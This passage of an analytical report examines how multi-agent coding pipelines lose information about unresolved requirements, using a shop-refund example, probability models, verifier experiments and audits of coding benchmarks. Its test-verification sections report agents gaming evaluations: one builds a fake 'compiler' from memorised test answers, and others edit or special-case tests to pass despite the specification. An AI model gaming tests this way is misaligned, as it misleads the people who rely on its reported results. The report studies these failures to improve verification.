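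Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), a news report on the study, quotes the senior author, Diyi Yang, as saying that the bottleneck is social intelligence, not coding skill. In the study, messages between agents significantly reduced conflicting edits for most of the models but did not significantly improve the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use for certain parameters, and their changes failed even though the edits did not conflict.

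In another case, one agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no reply. Both agents then continued with assumptions that may have been incompatible. The first agent had already noticed the gap, so it needed a rule for what to do when nobody answers, rather than better gap detection.

These pairs are not a pipeline, because neither agent built on the other's finished work. Each agent had a clear description of its own feature and mostly needed information about its partner's plans. An agent in the refund pipeline has a harder problem, because no other agent can tell it what the owner wants. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better.

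Earlier work had identified communication between agents as a weak point. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues collected more than 1,600 records of runs from seven popular systems. According to a summary in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they found 14 kinds of failure, grouped into faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. They argued that better models alone would not solve these problems, because capable members can still fail in a badly organised team. The refund pipeline fits that argument, because a more capable builder would still read "refund the price paid" as the owner's rule.

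A reviewer may have to decide which source to trust when the materials for a piece of software conflict. *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (2026) tested seven models on this, using 456 real Java methods, each in an original and a deliberately altered version. The models were somewhat useful, but they tended to miss code that had drifted from what it was supposed to do. In the refund example, the reviewer has even less to go on, because the code, the test and the specification don't conflict.

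Researchers could test this directly with a simple experiment. They would remove a rule from each of several complete specifications, run the rest through agents that specify, build, test and review, and record which stage, if any, flagged the missing rule. They could then repeat the runs, giving every agent either the original request or a list of the first agent's choices, to see which piece of lost information matters most.

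### Several guesses in one specification

If an agent fills n independent gaps in a specification and each guess is right with probability p, the chance that all of them are right is pⁿ. With ten gaps and p = 0.9, this is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so about two specifications in three will contain at least one wrong guess. To get all ten guesses right 90% of the time, the agent would need to be about 99% reliable on each gap.

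Later checks can improve these odds if they catch and correct wrong guesses. If a check catches a share d of them, the chance that none remains is

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))ⁿ

A check that catches half of the wrong guesses raises the chance from 35% to 60%. A second check that independently catches half of the rest raises it to 78%. If the second check finds only what the first found, the chance stays at 60%. Singh and Pawar's repeated checks came close to this case. In the refund pipeline, d is near zero because every later agent compares its work with what the first agent wrote.

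Guesses are not always independent, because several may depend on one belief about the owner. An agent that thinks the owner wants to be generous may refund the price paid, accept late returns and waive the restocking fee. These three guesses will probably all be right or all be wrong, depending on whether the agent is right about the owner. Suppose an agent makes ten guesses, each with a 90% chance of being right. If they are always right or wrong together, the chance of getting all ten right is 90%, compared with 35% if they are independent, but the chance of getting all ten wrong is 10%. The average number of wrong guesses is one in both cases.

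At the other extreme, every specification could contain exactly one wrong guess. Each guess would still be right 90% of the time, but no specification would be entirely right. The 35% figure is therefore only an illustration, and the true value could be anywhere from 0% to 90%, depending on how the guesses are related. An owner who discovers one wrong guess has reason to look for others that came from the same belief.

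An early guess can also affect later ones. If the first agent wrongly chooses the $36 rule, an agent that later builds exchanges or store credit may follow the same principle, and its guesses will then be right less than 90% of the time. The choice can determine which gaps exist, since the 50-cent case never arises under the $36 rule.

### Keeping the choice visible

A short note could preserve most of the information lost in the first hand-off: "The owner has not decided whether a return cancels the discount. I assumed it doesn't, so the refund is $36. If it does, the refund is $28." The note would have to stay attached to the rule at every stage, and someone would still have to show it to the owner.

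The experiments by Gong and colleagues suggest that such a note should be specific. Receivers recovered the most correct answers when they were told exactly where the draft was wrong. A general warning helped less, and pointing to the wrong place did not help at all. But Gong and colleagues already knew where the errors were, whereas an agent writing a specification knows only which choices it noticed making.

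Shi and colleagues doubt that text is the best way to pass on uncertainty, because explanations depend on how the agent words them and a single confidence score doesn't convey the reason for the doubt. They propose passing along part of the model's internal state instead. That state might help a second model decide when to check something, but the shop owner can't read it, so the pipeline also needs a written record when a person has to make the decision.

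*AgentAsk* (2025) describes a module that raises clarifying questions at the hand-offs between agents. This could expose the guess if the builder asked where the refund rule came from and the first agent said it had chosen the rule itself. But if the builder asked only whether returns cancel the discount, the first agent might say no, which would look like confirmation but only repeat the original guess.

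A written record also makes the rule easier to change later. In the shop's pipeline, switching to $28 means finding and changing the specification, the formula, the test and any later features that rely on the rule. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) presents a tool that links each assumption to the code that depends on it, so developers can review the assumption and, if it changes, update the affected code.

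When the owner is available, the pipeline can show her what each choice would do. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) suggests searching, much as CONTRA does, for cases where plausible readings lead to different behaviour, then asking the people concerned which result they want. When nobody can answer, it recommends limiting the agent to actions it can reverse, such as work in an isolated copy of the system. The shop's agents could therefore build and test the $36 version overnight, but the program couldn't pay anyone until the owner had seen both amounts.

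## What it proves when one agent passes another's work

In the shop's pipeline, the reviewer approved the $36 refund because the code matched a specification that already contained the first agent's guess. Suppose the owner adds a separate verifier. She gives it her original sentence, that the shop refunds returned items, and lets it run the program. The verifier writes some tests, sees the program pass them, and reports a pass.

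She now knows that, on the inputs the verifier tried, the program did what the verifier took her sentence to mean. She doesn't know whether it meets the specification, because the verifier tried only some inputs, or whether it does what she wants, because her sentence didn't specify the amount. The value of a pass therefore depends on how the verifier arrived at its reading of the specification and how thoroughly it tested.

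### Three ways to pass without being right

Sion and April's three objections to trusting a builder's own tests describe separate failures, and any of them can occur without the others.

They measure the effect of treating the tests as the goal with an evaluation gap:

Δ = Pr(program passes the visible tests) − Pr(program passes the hidden tests)

Both sets of tests come from the same specification, but the builder sees only the visible ones. A positive gap means the visible tests make the program look better than it is.

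In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap in 30 large programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature alone, and the hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test might do both in one query. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the hidden ones. The gap was wider for weaker models and tended to grow with the size of the program.

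Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means improving a score without doing the job the score is meant to measure. Some agents clearly did this, including one that produced a "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the test inputs. But an agent that honestly tries to make the features work together and fails will produce the same gap, and the larger gaps of weaker models fit that explanation just as well. In both cases, the owner would be wrong to rely on passes on the visible tests.

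In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed tests to contradict the specification, which made the agents' choice easier to interpret. They told the agents to follow the specification, so any program that passed the tests had violated it. Models from 2025 often passed anyway, for instance by editing the tests or writing special cases for them. Stricter instructions made this less common, and hiding the tests almost eliminated it, but agents that couldn't see the tests did worse on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's models also passed the altered tests much less often when they could stop and flag the task for a person, though this option made less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

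A test that expects $28 doesn't contradict the owner's sentence in this way. If a builder changes its formula to pass the test, it breaks no rule and just replaces its own guess with the tester's.

A program and its tests can also reflect the same misreading of the requirements, even when the agent isn't trying to game the tests. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer that sees only the code has nothing else to compare it with, and that a reviewer from the same model family as the builder may miss the same faults. If the builder and reviewer each miss 20% of faults, both will miss 4% if their misses are independent, but the full 20% if their misses are identical.

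Finally, a builder may understand the specification perfectly and still leave part of it untested. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* examines turning each clause of the specification into a test, since models tend to leave out invalid inputs and edge cases.

Agents write incomplete tests even when they have a good specification. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents detailed specifications for 165 open-source programs and asked them to write complete sets of tests. It then ran each program's tests on an average of 74 altered versions of that program, each of which broke one requirement. Claude Opus 5's tests caught 55.5% of the altered versions and GPT-6 Astra's caught 50.1%. The other four agents' tests each caught less than 40%.

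The models mostly failed to test enough combinations of inputs. One specification required a command to accept several file paths, and an altered version ignored the second path. Opus tried two paths and caught the fault, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried one and missed it. Sol wrote about a fifth as many tests as the reference sets contained. Misunderstanding doesn't explain these results. The original programs passed 96.1% of Opus's tests and 94.3% of Astra's, so nearly all the tests were valid. Programs that the same two models wrote from the specifications passed about 92% of the reference tests.

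Ordinary bugs are probably easier to catch, because Egashira and colleagues designed each altered version to differ from the original in one narrow respect. For 73% of the altered versions, only one reference test could detect the difference. They also removed ambiguities from the specifications, so their results concern omitted tests, and we can infer little from them about gaps in a specification. They did notice that developers' documentation for these kinds of programs was too incomplete to use.

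### When no expected output is justified

The $36 refund can pass without any of these failures. The builder hasn't misread the sentence or gamed a test, and a test may even cover that exact return. But the specification doesn't set a refund amount for that return, so any test that requires one specific amount has a false oracle.

A verifier that reaches this case can guess, leave it untested, or report the gap. If the program pays $36, the owner sees the following:

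| What the verifier does | Result | What the owner can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for $36 | Pass | Nothing about the gap |
| Tests for $28 | Fail | That two agents disagree, if somebody investigates |
| Leaves the case untested | Pass | Nothing about the gap |
| Reports the gap | An open question | That she has a decision to make |

The verifier could also avoid choosing between the rules by writing a looser test that accepts either $28 or $36. This test would still catch a program that pays $50. But a verifier that can write this test has already identified both rules, so it could also ask the owner which one applies.

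A failed $28 test is useful only if someone investigates why it failed. If the pipeline sends the failure straight back to the builder as a bug, the builder may change the formula, the test will pass, and the owner will never learn that there was a disagreement.

### How often a second reader exposes a gap

Suppose the sentence has two readings, and the builder and verifier each independently choose the more common one, $36, with probability p. Both choose it with probability p², and both choose the other with probability (1 − p)². The chance that they disagree is

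1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

When p = 0.9, the chance of disagreement is 18%, so a second reader fails to reveal the gap about four times out of five. Even when the two readings are equally common, the chance is only 50%.

Adding readers raises the chance of a disagreement only slowly. If each reader independently picks one of two options with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, the chance that five readers are not unanimous is 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵, or 41% when p = 0.9. Raising that chance to 90% would take 22 readers.

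A verifier is also much better at exposing unusual guesses than popular ones. It will disagree 90% of the time if the builder chooses $28, but only 10% of the time if the builder chooses $36. An owner who wants something unusual is therefore the least likely to benefit, because both agents will probably make the popular choice.

These figures are illustrative, and disagreement is less likely when the agents share defaults. If the two agents' choices have a correlation of ρ, the chance of disagreement falls to 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). With p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, it is 9%. If both agents always follow the same default, it is zero. Programs that one model wrote from ambiguous requirements mostly agreed with each other, so the correlation could be high when the builder and verifier use the same model.

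Engineers have studied a similar problem in N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a majority vote decides each output. The method works best if the teams' programs fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a missile-defence program from the same specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would by chance.

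*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents. It ran 48 programs, written in three languages using five harnesses, on a million random inputs. On 429 of these inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 if the failures had been independent. In 87 of the 158 pairs of programs from different harnesses where both failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

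Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their own analysis only partly supports this. The most common error was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle passing through all three points, which can be larger than necessary. A smaller group of failures did come from an ambiguity. The specification left open which of two equivalent ways to measure an angle the program should use, and the two can give different results under the program's approximate comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview used one and the reference program used the other, so the experiment counted Gemini's choice as a failure, making the reference program what this report calls a false oracle for those inputs.

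A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group of three on 419, because two correct programs can outvote a third that is wrong. Voting can't correct an error that two of the three share.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 12 models and 224 programming problems. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, where specifications are also more likely to have gaps, the figure was 72%. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. That share fell to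 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt made very little difference.

It isn't clear whether better models will make second readers more useful. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures differed more from those of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite for benchmark questions, where more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. The studies used different tasks and measures of agreement.

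Having agents express their interpretations in different forms may slightly reduce shared mistakes. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) compares pairs of incorrect formal specifications that models wrote for the same task. On one set of tasks, both specifications had the same mistake in 25.2% of pairs written in the same formal language and 21.9% of pairs written in different ones. On another set, the rates were 10.1% and 5.7%.

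These studies all measure shared errors on tasks that have a right answer. The formula depends on how often agents agree when the specification leaves the answer open, and that rate might be higher or lower.

### A fresh verifier against the builder's own tests

Sion and April's experiment comes closer to a pipeline with a separate verifier. They used three small Python services, each with ten written requirements. They wrote the first, which handles documents and payments. Mistral Medium 3.5 wrote the second, for booking rooms, and Qwen 3.7-Plus wrote the third, for equipment loans. Each service had a correct reference program and a set of seeded faults, 46 in total across the three services. Each fault was a small change to the reference program that the visible tests missed and the hidden tests caught.

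In each run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 received the specification and visible tests, then wrote a program and its own tests. A verifier working in a fresh context then wrote separate tests. It could not see the builder's conversation or reasoning. Sion and April tried several arrangements:

- In one, the verifier saw only the specification and the name of the class to test.
- In another, it saw the code from the start as well. It also received up to six altered versions of the program that its tests had failed to catch, and could add tests for them.
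- In the full arrangement, it wrote tests from the specification first. Sion and April froze those tests before it saw the code, and it could then add more.
- They also repeated the full arrangement with GPT-5.5 as the verifier, to see whether a model from another provider would catch more.

They ran every service five times and registered their two main hypotheses in advance. The table shows the share of seeded faults that each set of tests detected.

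| Who wrote the tests | Documents | Booking | Loans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Fresh verifier, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Fresh verifier, specification and code | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Fresh verifier, specification first, then code | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 verifier, specification first, then code | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

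The fresh verifier detected 95.4% of the faults, compared with 85.1% for the builder's tests. The verifier did better on 11 faults, the builder's tests did better on one, and they tied on 34, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006). The difference came from the documents and booking services. On equipment loans, the builder and all three Sonnet verifiers detected the same 14 of 15 faults every time.

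The builder missed these faults because it had not tested everything it had implemented correctly. In the documents service, for example, idempotency keys (the labels that stop a retried payment from charging twice) had to belong to a user, so that they still worked after the user logged in again. The builder implemented this rule correctly in every run but never tested it, and it never tested a similar rule about the markers that record a user's place in a long list. Its tests therefore detected the two faults that broke these rules in none of ten runs, while the full verifier detected them in six.

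The fresh context may not explain the whole gain. The full verifier also used about 126,000 extra tokens per service and could learn from the altered versions. The verifier that saw only the specification still beat the builder, so the altered versions can't explain all of it. But Sion and April didn't let the builder spend the same extra effort improving its own tests, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from independence and how much from a second attempt.

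Changing the verifier's provider did not help. The Sonnet verifier did better than GPT-5.5 on 13 faults, GPT-5.5 did better on none, and they tied on 33. Sion and April warn that this compares only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may simply have been worse at the task. It also used little more than half as many tokens as Sonnet. The result doesn't contradict Nogueira and colleagues' study, which found an advantage in mixing models. Mixing helps when one model makes mistakes that another doesn't, but here the builder's programs had no mistakes to find.

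The experiment can also establish only a limited amount about a pass, because every final program passed all the visible and hidden tests. Sion and April therefore saw no builder gaming its tests and no program that shared a misreading with its tests. They observed only omitted tests. Because there were no bad programs, they also couldn't measure how often a verifier would stop one from being released.

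### Which gaps the verifiers reported

Sion and April deliberately left five points open in the documents specification. They report how often the verifiers raised two of them: what ignoring letter case means outside the basic Latin characters, and whether an empty idempotency key is valid.

| Who could have raised it | Case outside basic Latin | Empty key |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet verifier, specification only | 4 of 5 runs | 3 of 5 runs |
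| Sonnet verifier, specification first, then code | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs |
| Sonnet verifier, specification and code | 0 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |
| GPT-5.5 verifier, specification first, then code | 0 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |
| Builder | 0 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |

Nobody asked whether an administrator may read every document, although Sion and April use that very question to illustrate an open point.

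Reading the specification before the code seems to have helped Sonnet notice these gaps. One plausible reason is that code always does something definite with an empty key, so a verifier that sees the code first may take that behaviour as intended. Similarly, a verifier that sees a formula producing $36 might never consider $28. But GPT-5.5 also read the specification first and raised neither point, so reading order alone wasn't enough.

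Sonnet reported the two gaps 15 times out of a possible 20, which is encouraging compared with the 18% chance of disagreement in the example. A verifier can expose a gap by reporting it, even when it agrees with the builder. However, these are only two gaps in one small service, and one is a common kind of edge case. The specification-first stage produced at least one open question in 91.1% of runs. If most of those questions were trivial, an owner might stop reading them.

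### Correct programs that the tests blocked

Sion and April also examined what would happen if a program had to pass every test before release. All 15 final programs were correct, so any block was a mistake. The full Sonnet verifier's tests blocked 14 programs, the specification-only verifier's tests blocked 13, and tests from the verifier that saw the code from the start blocked 11. GPT-5.5's tests blocked four. The builder's own tests blocked none, as expected, because the builder had kept revising its work until they passed.

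Most of these blocks came from a defect in the experiment's harness. Some verifier tests were meant to run repeatedly with different inputs, but the harness ran them with no inputs, so they crashed on every program, including the correct reference. The defect accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that Sion and April had counted as invalid. A builder pointed out the problem when it rejected the failures and kept its program unchanged. After Sion and April reran the affected tests properly, the full Sonnet verifier still blocked eight correct programs, the other two Sonnet verifiers blocked six each, and GPT-5.5 blocked none. The conclusions about fault detection didn't change.

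Genuine false oracles were only 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests, but even a low rate can block many releases when a program has to pass every test. If each test independently has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, a set of 100 tests has about a 50% chance of containing at least one that blocks a correct program.

Two blocks remained when Sion and April counted only the tests they had classified as valid. Both came from tests that required the documents service to accept passwords made of characters that a computer can't encode. The specification left this open, and the reference program happened to accept such passwords while the builder's program did not. Sion and April had classified a test as valid if the reference program passed it, so this check couldn't catch a false oracle that matched an arbitrary choice in the reference program. It would also miss a $36 test if the reference program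 paid $36.

Invalid tests did not make any final program incorrect. But Sion and April measured correctness with hidden tests that avoided the points the requirements left open. A builder could have changed its behaviour on one of those points to satisfy a verifier without affecting this result.

### False oracles written by people

Human testers also require behavior that nobody specified. Before their main study, Sion and April had the builder solve 20 short problems from established benchmarks. It solved 19 and failed the other only because the hidden tests required a particular result for a negative number, a case the problem didn't cover.

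The same thing happened on a much larger scale in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks that AI companies used to compare coding models. Each task gives the agent an issue description, then runs hidden tests from the change the project's developers accepted. Three software engineers had reviewed each task to remove unclear descriptions and unfair tests. Vijayvargiya and colleagues took the complete issues in Ambig-SWE from this set.

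OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, so they rejected other programs that worked.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description never mentioned.
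- The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

In one task, about reading type information in Python programs, the tests imported a function called "get_annotation". The task description didn't include that name, so a working solution that used a different name would fail. In another, the developers had fixed three problems in one change. The task description covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

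Together, tests that demanded unstated details or functions affected 54.3% of the audited tasks. The rate across the full benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI audited tasks that a model had often failed. It found about 75 affected tasks, or 15% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be others among the tasks it did not audit.

A pass on such a task can also be misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. The model had apparently remembered it from training, so its pass was no evidence that the description was complete.

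OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing its 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two separate reviews. In one, AI agents reviewed the tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, classifying 27.4% as broken. In the other, engineers classified 34.1% as broken. The problems included overly strict tests, unstated requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests that let incomplete solutions pass. In one task described in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions specified one space, but the hidden test required two.

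Independent checks found some of the same problems. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of 100 random tasks. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the requested behaviour. In one task, the developers had once made an "is not one of" operator behave exactly like "is one of", and the tests still required the mistake. A commenter who audited the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or narrow tests. Both audits are informal, and the post relies partly on Claude's analysis.

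In its second audit, OpenAI used the label "underspecified prompts" for what it had earlier called "wide tests". Either label can fit a task whose tests check for something the description omits. To decide whether to fix the tests or the description, someone has to know what the owner wanted.

### A contract that lists open questions

Sion and April want the owner to deal with these questions before anyone writes the program. Their Verification Contract lists the guarantees that follow from each requirement and the evidence needed to support each guarantee. An agent can draft the contract for a person to approve, and the builder can't change it afterwards to suit the program.

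In the example about document owners, one guarantee is that no request by one user returns another user's document, whether through a direct link, a search or an export. The required evidence includes tests of long sequences of requests and versions of the program altered to break its permission checks, all of which the tests must catch. The question about administrators is listed below these as open.

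A contract for the shop might look like this:

- *Requirement:* The shop refunds returned items.
- *Guarantees:* Every returned item produces one refund. The shop never refunds more than the customer paid.
- *Evidence:* Tests of many sequences of purchases, returns and repeated requests.
- *Open question:* If a return takes an order below $100, does the customer lose the discount on the items she keeps? A yes means a refund of $28 in the original example, and a no means $36.

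Drafting the contract can expose further problems. If the owner answers yes, the 50-cent case comes back, so the guarantee that every return produces a refund no longer holds. The limit on refunds is sensible, but it isn't in the owner's sentence either. The drafter added it, and the owner has to notice this when she approves the contract. Sion and April acknowledge that nobody has solved the problem of deriving such guarantees without inventing requirements.

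Once the program exists, the verifier tests it and reports any violation to the builder as an example, with the input, the result and the guarantee that the program broke. It keeps its test code private so that the builder can't write a program just to satisfy the tests. The builder can dispute an example that contradicts the specification. The refund of $28 doesn't contradict the specification, so the builder would need to be able to object on the weaker ground that the specification doesn't require that amount. The pipeline would then have to send the disagreement to the owner.

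At the end, the owner receives a report that marks each requirement as verified, partly verified, violated or not verified, and describes the evidence and what the evidence doesn't cover. Sion and April avoid combining these results into one score because there is no established way to do so. If the refund question is still open, the report should show this even when every test has passed, and the owner can then decide whether to release the program.

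The list contains only the questions somebody noticed, though, and an owner could easily mistake a short list for a complete one. In the experiment, it would have omitted the administrator question every time. Sion and April haven't yet tested the contract, because they gave the verifiers the specifications directly and didn't produce contracts or reports. They call for a study of whether people who receive such a report make better release decisions than people who see ordinary test results.
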